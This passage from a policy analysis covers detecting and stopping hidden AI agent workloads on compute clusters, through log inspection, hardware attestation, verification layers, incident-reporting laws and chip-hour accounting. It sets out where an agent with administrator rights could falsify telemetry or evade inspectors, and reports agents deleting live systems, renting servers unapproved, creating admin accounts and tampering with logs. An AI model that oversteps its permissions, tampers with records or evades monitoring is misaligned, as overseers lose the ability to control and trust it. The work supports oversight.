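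To go further, someone has to read the inputs and outputs. Anthropic's review of its old hacking tests found the break-ins within about a day, which shows that this can work. But the reviewers knew roughly what they were looking for, and the models had not tried to disguise it. An agent that expected an inspection could make its requests look like ordinary programming.

Take the hidden copy that produces 0.016 per cent of a cluster's records, and suppose an inspector recognises one in ten of those records as suspicious. By the sampling formula, the inspector would have to read about 187,000 records to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. If the inspector also wrongly flags one honest record in a thousand, there will be about 187 false alarms for every three real ones. A team could investigate that many, but the calculation depends heavily on the one-in-ten figure, which is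 a guess because nobody has measured it for an agent trying to avoid detection.

People could not read so many records, so Cankaya proposes AI inspectors that work inside the sealed environment. He cites a protocol that limits an inspector's answers to "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The suspect agent will have written much of the text that the inspector reads, and could include instructions meant to mislead the inspector. An inspector built from the same model as the suspect might also share its blind spots or its aims. The verifier would do better to use several unrelated models and test them regularly with planted examples.

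Inspection would also reduce users' privacy considerably, because the operator would have to keep their prompts and the model's answers for as long as the agreement required. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues assume that a chat service adds about 200 bytes of packaging to each token it sends. At that rate, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second would generate roughly 7 petabytes a day before compression. The archive would contain medical questions, business plans and private conversations, and an agent with administrator rights might be able to read it.

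Keeping the data in a sealed environment limits what the verifier learns, but even the decision to report an error can reveal something. Cankaya therefore suggests limiting how many errors the parties will accept. Anthropic's Clio system, which analyses how customers use Claude, shows staff only general summaries and does not trigger automatic enforcement. Such restrictions protect customers but make it harder for a person to tell a real alarm from a false one.

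The balance is different for a developer's internal agents. Their records contain more company secrets and usually fewer customer conversations. The developer can read those records in full without permission from its customers or a rival government.

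## Keeping the measurements out of the agent's reach

Every check described so far relies on readings or records collected on or near the monitored machines. An agent that can change those records doesn't need to disguise its work. Its chances of changing them depend on where they are created and who runs the systems they pass through.

### The path of one reading

Suppose a chip draws 600 watts while its operator believes it is idle. A sensor next to the chip measures the current, and the chip's firmware converts this to a number. The driver, the program through which the server controls the chip, reads the number. Monitoring software on the server (the host) sends it to a log store, and someone at the company later uses the logs to write a report for the verifier.

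| Stage | Who could alter the reading if people run the systems | What changes if agents run them |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A technician with access to the hardware | Nothing, unless a person helps the agent |
| Firmware | The manufacturer, or an intruder who finds a flaw | An agent that is good at finding flaws could be the intruder |
| Driver and monitoring software | The server's administrators | An agent with administrator rights can do it alone |
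| Log store | The staff who manage storage, often a separate team | The same agent may manage storage too |
| Report | The staff who write it | An agent may draft it, or honest staff may copy false figures |

Firmware is the first serious obstacle for an agent trying to tamper with the measurements. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that many devices run only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature, whereas an administrator can easily replace ordinary software. But this protection ends once a measurement leaves the chip. According to Monfared and colleagues, even an Nvidia H100 has no built-in way to seal its logs against tampering by a dishonest host.

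Most servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer that staff use to restart or repair the machine remotely. It has its own access to power readings, so a verifier could compare its figures with the driver's. But Petrie and Aarne warn that its readings may be easier to fake because it is not on the main data route to and from the chip. An agent that maintains servers would probably also have access to the controller.

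When people run these systems, falsifying a reading at several stages takes several teams, and any member might object. If a company uses agents instead, the same model may update drivers, tidy logs and draft reports. The assessor should therefore combine the agents' permissions, as with Sahoo and Shenk's group of five, and count the stages the agents can reach together.

Rahman and Tajdari say their telemetry classifier needs two guarantees from the hardware when the operator is the one trying to evade detection. Nobody can switch off or change the readings at the chip, and nobody can feed invented readings into the channel to the verifier. They point out that software alone can provide neither guarantee.

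### Agents with administrator rights

Companies have begun to give agents this kind of access. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let the company's coding agent Kiro change a live system that helped customers manage their cloud costs. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that the agent chose to delete and rebuild the system's environment, which caused a 13-hour interruption. A bill is one of the few places where a customer might notice machines that an agent has rented, so even an accidental outage of a cost tool can remove a check on the agent.

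Kiro normally needs approval from two people before it deploys a change, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026). In the AWS outage, it had inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, and a configuration error gave it even more access. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon blames user error and calls the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence". Internal documents originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents, according to Fortune (2026).

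Amazon's explanation is hardly more reassuring for a verifier, because if an engineer's mistake can remove a two-person rule, an operator can't rely on that rule to protect its logs.

Smaller customers have had similar trouble. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that rented five large AWS servers without anyone's approval in May 2026 and ran up a $6,531 bill in 24 hours. A server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. At the cost per chip used earlier, $6,531 would have paid for about 270 H100s for a day, before any rental markup. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

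Agents can also do damage faster than a person can respond. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that a coding agent erased a company's database in nine seconds. If an agent can reach the log store, a copy of the logs has to go off-site almost as soon as the machines write them.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm without any attacker. Cyera sells security products for AI, so it has an interest in a high count. The cases above were accidents, and none involved a falsified reading. They show that agents hold the necessary permissions, but provide little evidence of how often an agent would use them to hide something. OpenAI's agents came closer to doing that when they created administrator accounts on a research cluster and tried to tamper with logs elsewhere.

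### What the hardware could guarantee

Hardware-enabled mechanisms would move part of the checking to places where an administrator has less control. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys the options, drawing on a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers.

Most of them begin with secure boot, in which the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware each time it starts. Some devices also refuse older signed versions, because those may contain flaws the manufacturer has since fixed. An agent with full control of the host could still replace the driver, but it would need a flaw in the firmware, or the manufacturer's signing key, to change what the chip itself does.

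The chip can then sign its own readings:

1. A security module, a small protected part of the chip, creates a private key and a matching public key. The private key never leaves the module.
2. The verifier receives the public key before any measurements begin.
3. A meter on the chip records the work done, for example by counting operations.
4. The module signs the record with the private key.
5. The verifier uses the public key to check that the record came from that chip and that nobody has changed it since.

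Once records are signed, the verifier has to rely much less on the driver, the host and the log store. An administrator could still delete a signed record, but if a counter that only goes up numbered the records, the missing number would reveal the deletion. With trustworthy operation counts, the verifier would not need a classifier to find work on the supposedly idle chip. If the chip were running at 4 × 10^14 operations per second, its daily count would be about 3.5 × 10^19, when it should be close to zero.

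The signature shows only where a record came from. O'Gara and colleagues stress that the module can process its input correctly and still produce a worthless result if the input is false. The meter and its connection to the module therefore need protection too.

Much of the protection is physical. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one reacts automatically, for instance by erasing the key or disabling the chip. Tamper evidence is enough for checking past work if inspectors visit, but a promise about future work requires a response that takes effect before the attacker can use the chip.

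The hardware could also enforce limits. Under offline licensing, a chip would stop after a set amount of work until it received a new licence from a regulator. This would limit how long stolen chips remained useful, but an agent on a working cluster could use part of the operator's allowance, though the operator might notice the licences running out early. Another proposal caps the number of chips that can exchange data at high speed. Such a cap could prevent a large training run, but it would have to be set below sixteen chips to stop the copy of Kimi K3 described earlier, which would also affect ordinary customers who run models of that size.

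Mauricio Baker and colleagues go further in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They outline firmware that would issue a signed certificate for every job, stating which model and data produced the result. The operator could not skip or delete a certificate. This would address the main gap in re-execution, which can't sample a job that nobody recorded. The firmware would need secure boot that nobody can turn off. It would also need a reliable way to recognise a model's weights even if someone has disguised them, which remains an unsolved problem.

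### A separate processor in a sealed box

In Petrie and Aarne's design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a small "guarantee processor" checks the AI chip's work against agreed rules, rather than relying on the chip to report on itself. A secure enclosure protects both from tampering. In the stronger version, all data entering or leaving the chip must pass through the guarantee processor. The verifier would then receive a signed statement that the chip had followed the rules, without seeing the model or the data.

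The guarantee processor can be much simpler than an AI chip, so its designers could publish the design for outsiders to inspect. It must still be fairly fast, because to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, it would need roughly 1/192 of the chip's speed. Petrie and Aarne want the whole system to add little to the cost of a data centre. They roughly guess that an extra 1 to 2 per cent would be acceptable in ordinary circumstances, and 5 per cent if regulations require it.

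The rules can change only if enough of the parties named in advance approve the update. An agent that had obtained one party's signing key could not install new rules with that key alone. An agent working for several of the parties could undermine this protection, so each party should keep its key on a machine that its agents can't use.

### What exists today

| Function | Already available | Still a proposal |
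|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Common in AI chips | A version that always stays on and supports outside verification |
| Signed records | Confidential computing, which can sign a record of the software and data loaded | Signed counts of all operations and a certificate for every job |
| Tamper protection | Sealed enclosures for small cryptographic devices | Enclosures for AI servers, which give off far more heat |
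| Limits on use | No privacy-preserving rate limits built into current AI chips | Licences and caps on connections between chips |

Confidential computing runs a program in a protected area of a machine, designed to keep the machine's owner from reading what is inside. Nvidia had released an early version for single servers by April 2025, when Petrie and Aarne wrote. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were using confidential computing features to build signed records of how a developer trained a model. Britain's AISI had also tried confidential computing in a pilot of private safety tests with Anthropic.

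The flexHEG design was much further from use. Someone had built a prototype that measures a chip's power, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still describes the full devices as conceptual. Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. They also estimated that new chips with the hardware built in would displace older chips in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on the hardware. If that work started in December 2026, the new chips would displace the older ones between 2030 and 2034.

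Retrofitting could be faster. The network card, which connects a server's chips to other servers, is a promising place for a guarantee processor because operators can replace it without replacing the chips. Amazon already fits its own network cards to some Nvidia systems. Replacing the chips would be very expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that four million H100s, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

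Existing products have a mixed security record. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protected areas in Intel and AMD processors, and Monfared and colleagues cite a low-cost break of Nvidia's version in 2025. Nvidia says its product is not meant to resist advanced physical attacks. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its own and AMD's security technologies. These features are therefore not ready for a treaty between rivals who own the machines and can take them apart.

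An agent working without human help is in a weaker position than those rivals because it can search for flaws in firmware but can't open a server or attach a probe. Hardware that would fail against a government might still resist an agent for some time. O'Gara and colleagues say that today's protected areas were not designed to resist untrusted operators with unsupervised access to the hardware. An agent on its own is more like the remote attackers they were designed to resist, although it may be better at finding flaws than their designers expected. The defender loses this advantage if a human operator helps the agent.

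### When neither the host nor the chip is trustworthy

Until better hardware is widespread, a verifier may have to check machines that could give false readings at every level. Monfared and colleagues consider four settings. In the worst, the verifier can trust neither the host nor the chip. In two others, it can trust the host but not the chip. In the last, both run in the manufacturer's confidential mode, which protects data but does not fully account for how the chip is used.

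In the worst setting, the verifier is left with the timed puzzles described earlier, of which the researchers tried four kinds:

- **Hashing** occupies many of the chip's general-purpose cores at once. On an older Nvidia T4, a small language model running at the same time slowed the answers moderately, and a model with 7 billion weights slowed them more.
- **Long chains of arithmetic** can't be split among cores. Their solving times vary much less than those of hashing puzzles, so delays are easier to recognise.
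- **Large matrix multiplications** use the same specialised circuits as language models. On an H100, larger models caused longer delays.
- **A memory test** checks whether a large block of random data is still in the chip's own memory.

The memory test gave the clearest result. It stored 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100 and sent questions at unpredictable times within a two-minute period. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's memory instead of the chip's. A model with 72 billion weights pushed part of the data out of the chip's memory, and the delay exposed the model. The test used almost no extra power and barely slowed other work, but the random data took up most of the chip's memory.

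On chips that an operator has declared idle, that is an advantage. The copy of Kimi K3 described earlier takes up about 103 gigabytes on each of sixteen H200s, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. A 60-gigabyte block would leave 81 gigabytes free, so the same weights would need at least 21 chips. With a 120-gigabyte block, they would need at least 79. On chips that serve customers, the block would compete with the declared model for memory, so a verifier could use only a small one.

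These results come from a T4 and an H100. The researchers left the choice of alarm thresholds to later work and did not measure how often the tests would miss a hidden workload or raise a false alarm. The tests can identify a chip's model but not the individual chip, which is a weakness in a data center with thousands of identical chips. The verifier would also have to send the puzzles and time the answers from its own machine, because an agent that administered the server running that software could forge the times as easily as any other reading.

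### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers because no single mechanism is reliable enough alone. They call the layers "largely independent" and argue that each, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. Their proposal is meant to catch states that secretly break an agreement on a large scale.

| Layer | How it would expose a violation | If an agent has hidden the work from every person |
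|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chips record and sign what they do | Can work if the agent can't defeat the firmware |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy the data passing between machines | Can work for data that crosses a tap |
| Analog sensors | Meters and reruns show whether declared work accounts for the chips' activity | Can work for large workloads |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report what they know | Nobody knows anything to report |
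| Interviews | Employees reveal a violation by accident or contradict each other | Employees truthfully deny it |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | Informants know nothing, but the other methods may help |

The layers that depend on staff are effective because it is hard for a large group of people to keep a secret. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors named by OpenAI for GPT-4, 529 by Meta for Llama 3 and 1,254 by Google for Gemini. A government that hid a project of that size would have to trust many people, but a workload that an agent started by itself might have no human witnesses.

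Interviews might still turn up something odd, such as a group of chips that always seems to be under repair. Interviewers would have to ask staff whether they have seen anything they can't explain, as well as whether they have broken the rules.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that automation could reduce the number of people involved in AI development and make these layers less effective. They expect some people to remain as managers, overseers and data-centre workers, and suggest training AIs that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. These "AI whistleblowers" might work well against a dishonest company, but they offer much less assurance against a scheming model, because the developer would be relying on the same model, or one trained in a similar way, to report its own copies.

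The layers also protect each other less well against an agent. Baker and colleagues argue that a state trying to defeat the chips' security would need people to find flaws or tamper with hardware, and that any of them might talk. An agent that finds the flaws itself needs no such people, so the technical layers lose the protection that the risk of a leak would give them against a human conspiracy.

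### One flaw, several failures

Independence matters because the chance that every layer misses a violation is the product of their separate chances only if the layers fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of six layers misses a large violation 30 per cent of the time. If they are independent, all six miss it with probability

0.3^6 ≈ 0.07 per cent

If no person knows about the work and the three personnel layers always miss it, the figure becomes

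0.3^3 = 2.7 per cent

Now suppose there is also a 20 per cent chance that the agent finds a software flaw that disables both the chips' security features and the analysis of the network taps. In that case only the sensors remain, so the total is

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.027 ≈ 8.2 per cent

If the same flaw also disabled the software that analyses the sensor readings, the figure would be 22 per cent, about 300 times the original estimate. The sensors would almost always miss a workload as small as a single copy of a model, and the true figure for such a workload could be much higher.

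Different layers could realistically share a flaw. Baker and colleagues observe that many technical mechanisms need the same kinds of secure software and hardware, and suggest that shared solutions may be possible. One candidate is a small hypervisor, software that separates programs running on the same machine. Some hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines of code, while the Linux operating system has millions, so experts can audit them thoroughly. But if three layers rely on the same hypervisor, an agent that finds one new flaw in it may be able to defeat all three.

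Using several suppliers helps only with some kinds of failure. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority's answer. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised independently, at least two will be compromised with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 per cent

That would be a useful defence against a manufacturer that has built in a back door. But all three processors would run the same instructions, so a mistake in those instructions would affect all three.

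A flaw of this kind would not affect a separate power meter, but the meter may be badly calibrated, a person may move it, or the hidden workload may be too small for it to detect. Baker and colleagues recommend keeping sensors as simple as possible and off the internet, and inspecting a random sample for tampering.

The verifier can also use a meter to check the telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari compared the power the chip reported with readings from an ordinary smart plug for 49 workloads on a desktop computer, matching the times to within half a second. An agent that reported busy chips as idle would create a gap between the reported and metered power. For the sixteen-chip copy, the gap would be about 20 kilowatts, too little to notice at the building's supply. On a circuit that supplies 100 kilowatts, it would be a fifth of the load, which a meter should easily pick up. Meters close to the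 racks would therefore be far more useful for catching forged telemetry than one at the building's supply, though the verifier would need many of them.

### Agents that help the defenders

Defenders can use agents too. Developers could have them search firmware for flaws before an attacker finds them, read more logs than any human team could, and investigate suspicious measurements. Defenders also have the source code, permission to test it and, in a large company, far more computing power than an agent hiding on a few chips.

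Baker and colleagues make a version of this argument. They think AI auditors could design new tests in response to what they find, as human inspectors do, and that the verifier could then erase the auditors' memory to protect the operator's secrets. They also cite research on language models that find vulnerabilities, and they expect AI to reduce the cost of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as specified. Even a very capable agent would struggle to attack a small program with a correct proof, provided that the specification covered everything that mattered.

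All of this is plausible, but it only describes what agents could do. In 2025, Baker and colleagues thought it was unclear when AI auditors would be capable and reliable enough, and they report no trial in which defending agents protected a verification system from attacking ones. The closest experiment is Rahman and Tajdari's five rounds of disguise and detection, in which the defender improved each time it saw a new disguise. But the defender relied on true readings from the hardware, so the experiment can't show whether defending agents could stop attacking ones from falsifying those readings.

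Finding a flaw also helps the defender only if someone can repair it. An operator can update monitoring software within hours. Manufacturers can update some firmware the same way, but some is permanently written into the chip, and flaws in the circuits usually remain until the chip is replaced. Defending agents would therefore help most while a chip is still being designed. But Baker and colleagues report that hardware companies have an incentive to put performance and early release ahead of security, and that they rarely invite leading outside experts to attack their products.

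Reading logs will probably help sooner, since operators already have them. But someone still has to act on what an agent finds there, and in June 2026 OpenAI's staff let their hacking test continue after a genuine alert.

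## Reporting and stopping a workload nobody authorised

Three American states and the European Union now require AI developers to report serious incidents, but the deadlines start only when the developer learns of an incident or has good reason to suspect one. If an agent hides a workload for six months, the report will come at least six months after the workload began, even if the developer meets its deadline.

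The state laws forbid developers from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer deceived by its own agent would probably qualify for this exemption.

### Safety incidents under state law

California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and they define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways:

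- Someone, or the model itself, gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The laws define such a risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
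- A model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behaviour don't count.

A hidden workload does not injure anyone by itself, so an agent could copy its weights to rented machines and run there for a year without causing an incident under the first three definitions.

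The deception clause is more promising, but it has several conditions. An agent that forges chip readings deceives its developer, but one that fools a cloud company or the owner of a hacked server may not be deceiving its developer. An agent that starts twenty extra machines and forgets them deceives nobody. Even when an agent does deceive its developer, someone at the developer has to decide whether the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer has an interest in the answer.

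Anthropic's three break-ins would probably not have required a report under these definitions, since they injured nobody and Anthropic found no sign that Claude was trying to escape the company's control. OpenAI's case is closer to requiring one, because its agents tried to tamper with logs. They did so during a hacking test, but lawyers could argue over whether the exception for tests applies, because a test of attacks on practice targets is not obviously designed to make a model subvert its developer's monitoring.

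New York's legislators first passed a broader definition of an incident. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event suggested that the model could cause critical harm. That provision would have covered many hidden workloads, but the amended act omits it. California's legislators also limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. There is a reasonable case for narrow definitions, because agents often do small things nobody asked for, and a regulator that received a report of each would soon stop reading them.

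The rules on internal use are broader. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months. These duties cover agents working as insiders and administrators, but they don't require a company to find out what all its chips are doing.

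### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires the developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires companies that sign it to report a model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of that involvement. They must report even if nobody is hurt, and even if they only suspect the model was involved, as long as its involvement is reasonably likely.

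The code explicitly counts self-exfiltration as such a breach, and defines it to include a model gaining access to its own weights in secure storage or transferring them out. An agent that copied its weights onto spare chips in the same building would therefore probably be covered. An agent that sent extra requests to a model already running would not be, since it would not have accessed or transferred the weights.

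| Law | Would a hidden workload count? | Does it cover internal use? | Deadline for a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only if someone is hurt, the damage is catastrophic, or the agent deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Yes | 15 days from discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Yes | 72 hours from deciding that an incident has occurred, or from having facts that support a reasonable belief |
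| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Yes | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief |
| EU AI Act, for companies that signed the code | Yes, if the agent takes weights from secure storage or attacks other systems, and the breach is serious | Partly, with an exemption for research | 5 days from awareness of the model's involvement |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

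Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the European code, but Meta has not, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). The larger uncertainty is whether the AI Act applies inside a laboratory. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A separate exception for purely internal processes doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The act might therefore cover an unreleased model when it maintains a company's servers but not during a training run or a test.

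The Commission may soon have to take a position. It has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, and in October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's break-ins. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies.

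People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment even though they occurred during internal research. Legal experts questioned that interpretation in October. If the Commission's view prevails, developers will have to treat their research clusters as regulated.

According to Christoph, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model with access to its source code, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, it can also ask a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawing a model from sale would not stop a copy on a hacked server. The Commission could ask a developer to shut down its own machines to reduce risk, but the article gives it no direct control over a data centre. Christoph adds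 that the unit supervising these models is small. One report recommended at least 160 staff by 2030.

### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no equivalent federal law. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

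- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

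Requiring approval before release would do little to stop an agent from hiding work on its developer's cluster, because the developer uses the model there before applying for approval. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators would be better able to catch it if they could see records of what the chips were doing as well as the model's test results. Liability would give companies a reason to look for hidden workloads that might harm outsiders.

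None of the three is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Accounts of compute that must add up

A reporting duty would suit hidden workloads better if it applied as soon as compute was missing, before anyone knew the cause. A bank whose books don't balance has to investigate, even without evidence of theft. A data-centre operator could keep a daily account of its chip-hours and report any gap above a set size that it could not explain within, for example, a week. The operator could comply even if it had been deceived about the cause.

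Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips. In one day it has 100,000 × 24 = 2.4 million chip-hours to account for. The figures for an imaginary day might look like this:

| Use of the chips | Chip-hours | Evidence from a separate source |
|---|---|---|
| Approved training jobs | 1,450,000 | A named person's approval of each job |
| Serving customers | 620,000 | Billing records |
| Approved internal use | 190,000 | Requests that match approved projects |
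| Idle | 80,000 | Power readings or a memory test |
| Under repair | 48,000 | Technicians' work orders |
| Unexplained | 12,000 | None |
| Total | 2,400,000 | The number of chips installed |

The unexplained 12,000 chip-hours are 0.5 per cent of the total, or 500 chips running all day. Those chips could run about 60 copies of a model that needs eight chips, or 31 copies of Kimi K3. At the cost used earlier, about $1 per chip-hour, the unexplained hours are worth $12,000 a day, or $4.4 million a year. That gives an operator a commercial reason to look for them, although the amount is a small part of an annual chip cost of about $875 million.

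An agent would try to hide the chip time it used under an innocent category, so each entry needs evidence from a separate source. Chips listed as under repair should have a work order from a technician who visited them, and chips listed as idle should draw little power. The account is worthless if one agent can edit both the scheduler's records and the evidence, because it could make them match.

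Chip-hours also don't measure how a busy chip divides its time. If an agent sends extra requests to a model that serves customers, those chips are already in the account. The operator would need a second account that compares all the text the model generated with the text that customers and approved projects requested.

### How large a gap would be noticed

No operator's records balance exactly. Jobs crash halfway, clocks differ between machines, and a scheduler may count a chip as busy while it waits for data. If these errors are random, with a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent of the day's total, a cluster with no hidden workload would still have at least 0.5 per cent of its hours missing about one day in six. The 12,000 missing hours would therefore not prove that anyone had run an unauthorised workload.

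Random errors partly cancel out over time. If the operator averages the gap over n days and investigates anything above three standard deviations, then

smallest gap it will investigate = 3 × 0.5% ÷ √n

| Days averaged | Smallest gap | Chips running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| 9 | 0.5% | 500 |
| 30 | 0.27% | 270 |
| 365 | 0.08% | 80 |

The 500 chips in the example would reach the limit after nine days. A single copy of Kimi K3 on sixteen chips would take 24 years.

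Separate accounts for smaller groups of machines would find such a copy much sooner. The cluster could be divided into 200 groups of 500 chips. If errors on different chips are independent, the error for each group would be about 7 per cent of its total, but sixteen chips would be 3.2 per cent of the group instead of 0.016 per cent of the cluster. The copy would reach the limit after about 44 days. Testing all 200 groups at once would produce a false alarm roughly one time in four, which is manageable. An agent could avoid this check by moving to another group every few weeks, but each move would give someone another chance to notice it.

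Constant errors are harder to handle because averaging doesn't remove them. If the records always omit 0.3 per cent of the chip-hours, the staff will come to see a gap of that size as normal. An agent that was already using 300 chips when the staff began keeping records could go unnoticed indefinitely as part of that gap. The operator should therefore explain any persistent gap, even if it never grows.

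The law should also set the limit in chip-hours rather than as a percentage, because 0.5 per cent at the largest known data centre is equivalent to 3,500 H100s.

### Who would audit the accounts

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must check whether the developer has followed its published safety framework, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. An auditor could treat compute accounts as one of those controls, but the law does not mention them. The White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors sooner, by 31 December 2026, Hashim and colleagues report.

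Financial auditors know how to compare records from separate sources and do surprise stock counts, but they would need help from engineers who understand schedulers and power meters. New York has put its Department of Financial Services in charge of the RAISE Act, so the officials responsible at least have experience reading audited accounts.

An auditor should test the operator's accounts as well as check their arithmetic. It could have a trusted engineer run an unlisted job of known size and see whether the accounts reveal it. If the job uses 500 chips for two weeks and no gap appears, the accounts can't be relied on to expose hidden workloads. The auditor should also read the meters directly and do its own calculations on machines that the operator's agents can't reach.

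When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company has a separate record of what it supplied, which the auditor can compare with the developer's own records. This comparison is much less useful when the developer and the cloud company are the same firm or close partners.

### Four ways to stop a workload

After finding a gap, an operator still has to stop the work that caused it, and can do so by taking away the agent's access, cancelling its jobs or switching off the machines. Future chips might also shut down by themselves when a licence expires.

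| Measure | What it requires | Positions it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking credentials | A complete list of the accounts and keys that the agent holds or has created | A tenant and an insider. An outsider only if every victim acts |
| Halting jobs | A scheduler that the agent doesn't control, and a way to identify its jobs | An insider, and a tenant through the cloud company |
| Switching off machines | Knowing where they are, and a person with access and authority | An insider and an administrator. An outsider only on machines that somebody has identified |
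| Letting chip licences lapse | Chips with the function built in, and a well-protected signing key | All five in principle, including a willing human operator |

Revoking credentials is quick and does little damage, so it is a sensible first step. But one forgotten account, like those OpenAI's staff had to remove, could let the agent back in. An agent that administers the identity system could also issue itself new credentials as fast as people revoke the old ones.

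Halting jobs has a similar weakness. Other agents may restart a halted job, as in Sahoo and Shenk's model, so an operator would also have to keep it from restarting. The operator would also need to know every version of the AI model in use, and in July OpenAI did not know this.

Switching off the machines works even against an agent with administrator access, because software can't run on a chip without electricity. Somebody has to reach the switches without relying on doors, telephones or control systems that the agent administers. Switching off a machine doesn't erase the weights on its drives, so staff must also wipe or replace the software before they restart it. Cutting the power does erase the evidence in the chips' working memory. Disconnecting the machines from the network first would give investigators time to copy that memory, but the agent might use the time to destroy records.

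At $1 per chip-hour, idling a 100,000-chip cluster for a day wastes $2.4 million, and the lost business could cost far more. The person on duty overnight may hesitate to shut down a cluster over one ambiguous alarm. In June, OpenAI's responders decided that a test didn't have to stop, even though stopping it would have cost much less. An operator should therefore decide in advance who may stop what, and let staff isolate a small group of machines without asking a senior manager. Frequent rehearsals would show whether the off switches work and how long a shutdown takes.

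None of these measures works if a human operator wants the agent to continue. Police or inspectors would then have to get whatever legal authority they need and enter the building.

### Licences that expire

With offline licensing, a regulator could stop a chip without finding it, by declining to renew its licence. This is the only measure that could work against a hidden cluster whose owner was helping the agent.

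The shorter the licence, the faster this works. If licences last 30 days and expire on different dates, the chips will stop 15 days after the decision on average, and the last of them after 30. Daily licences would stop them all within a day. But if the licensing office failed for two days under that system, every lawful chip would stop too, including those that hospitals and banks depend on. An agent that obtained the office's signing key could renew its own licences, or threaten to disrupt everyone else's.

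Most agents, however, would be using chips with a valid licence. To stop an insider by withholding licences, the regulator would have to let them lapse for the whole cluster, and the operator could shut the cluster down faster by cutting the power. If an outsider were running on machines at a thousand companies, the regulator would have to know which companies' licences to refuse.

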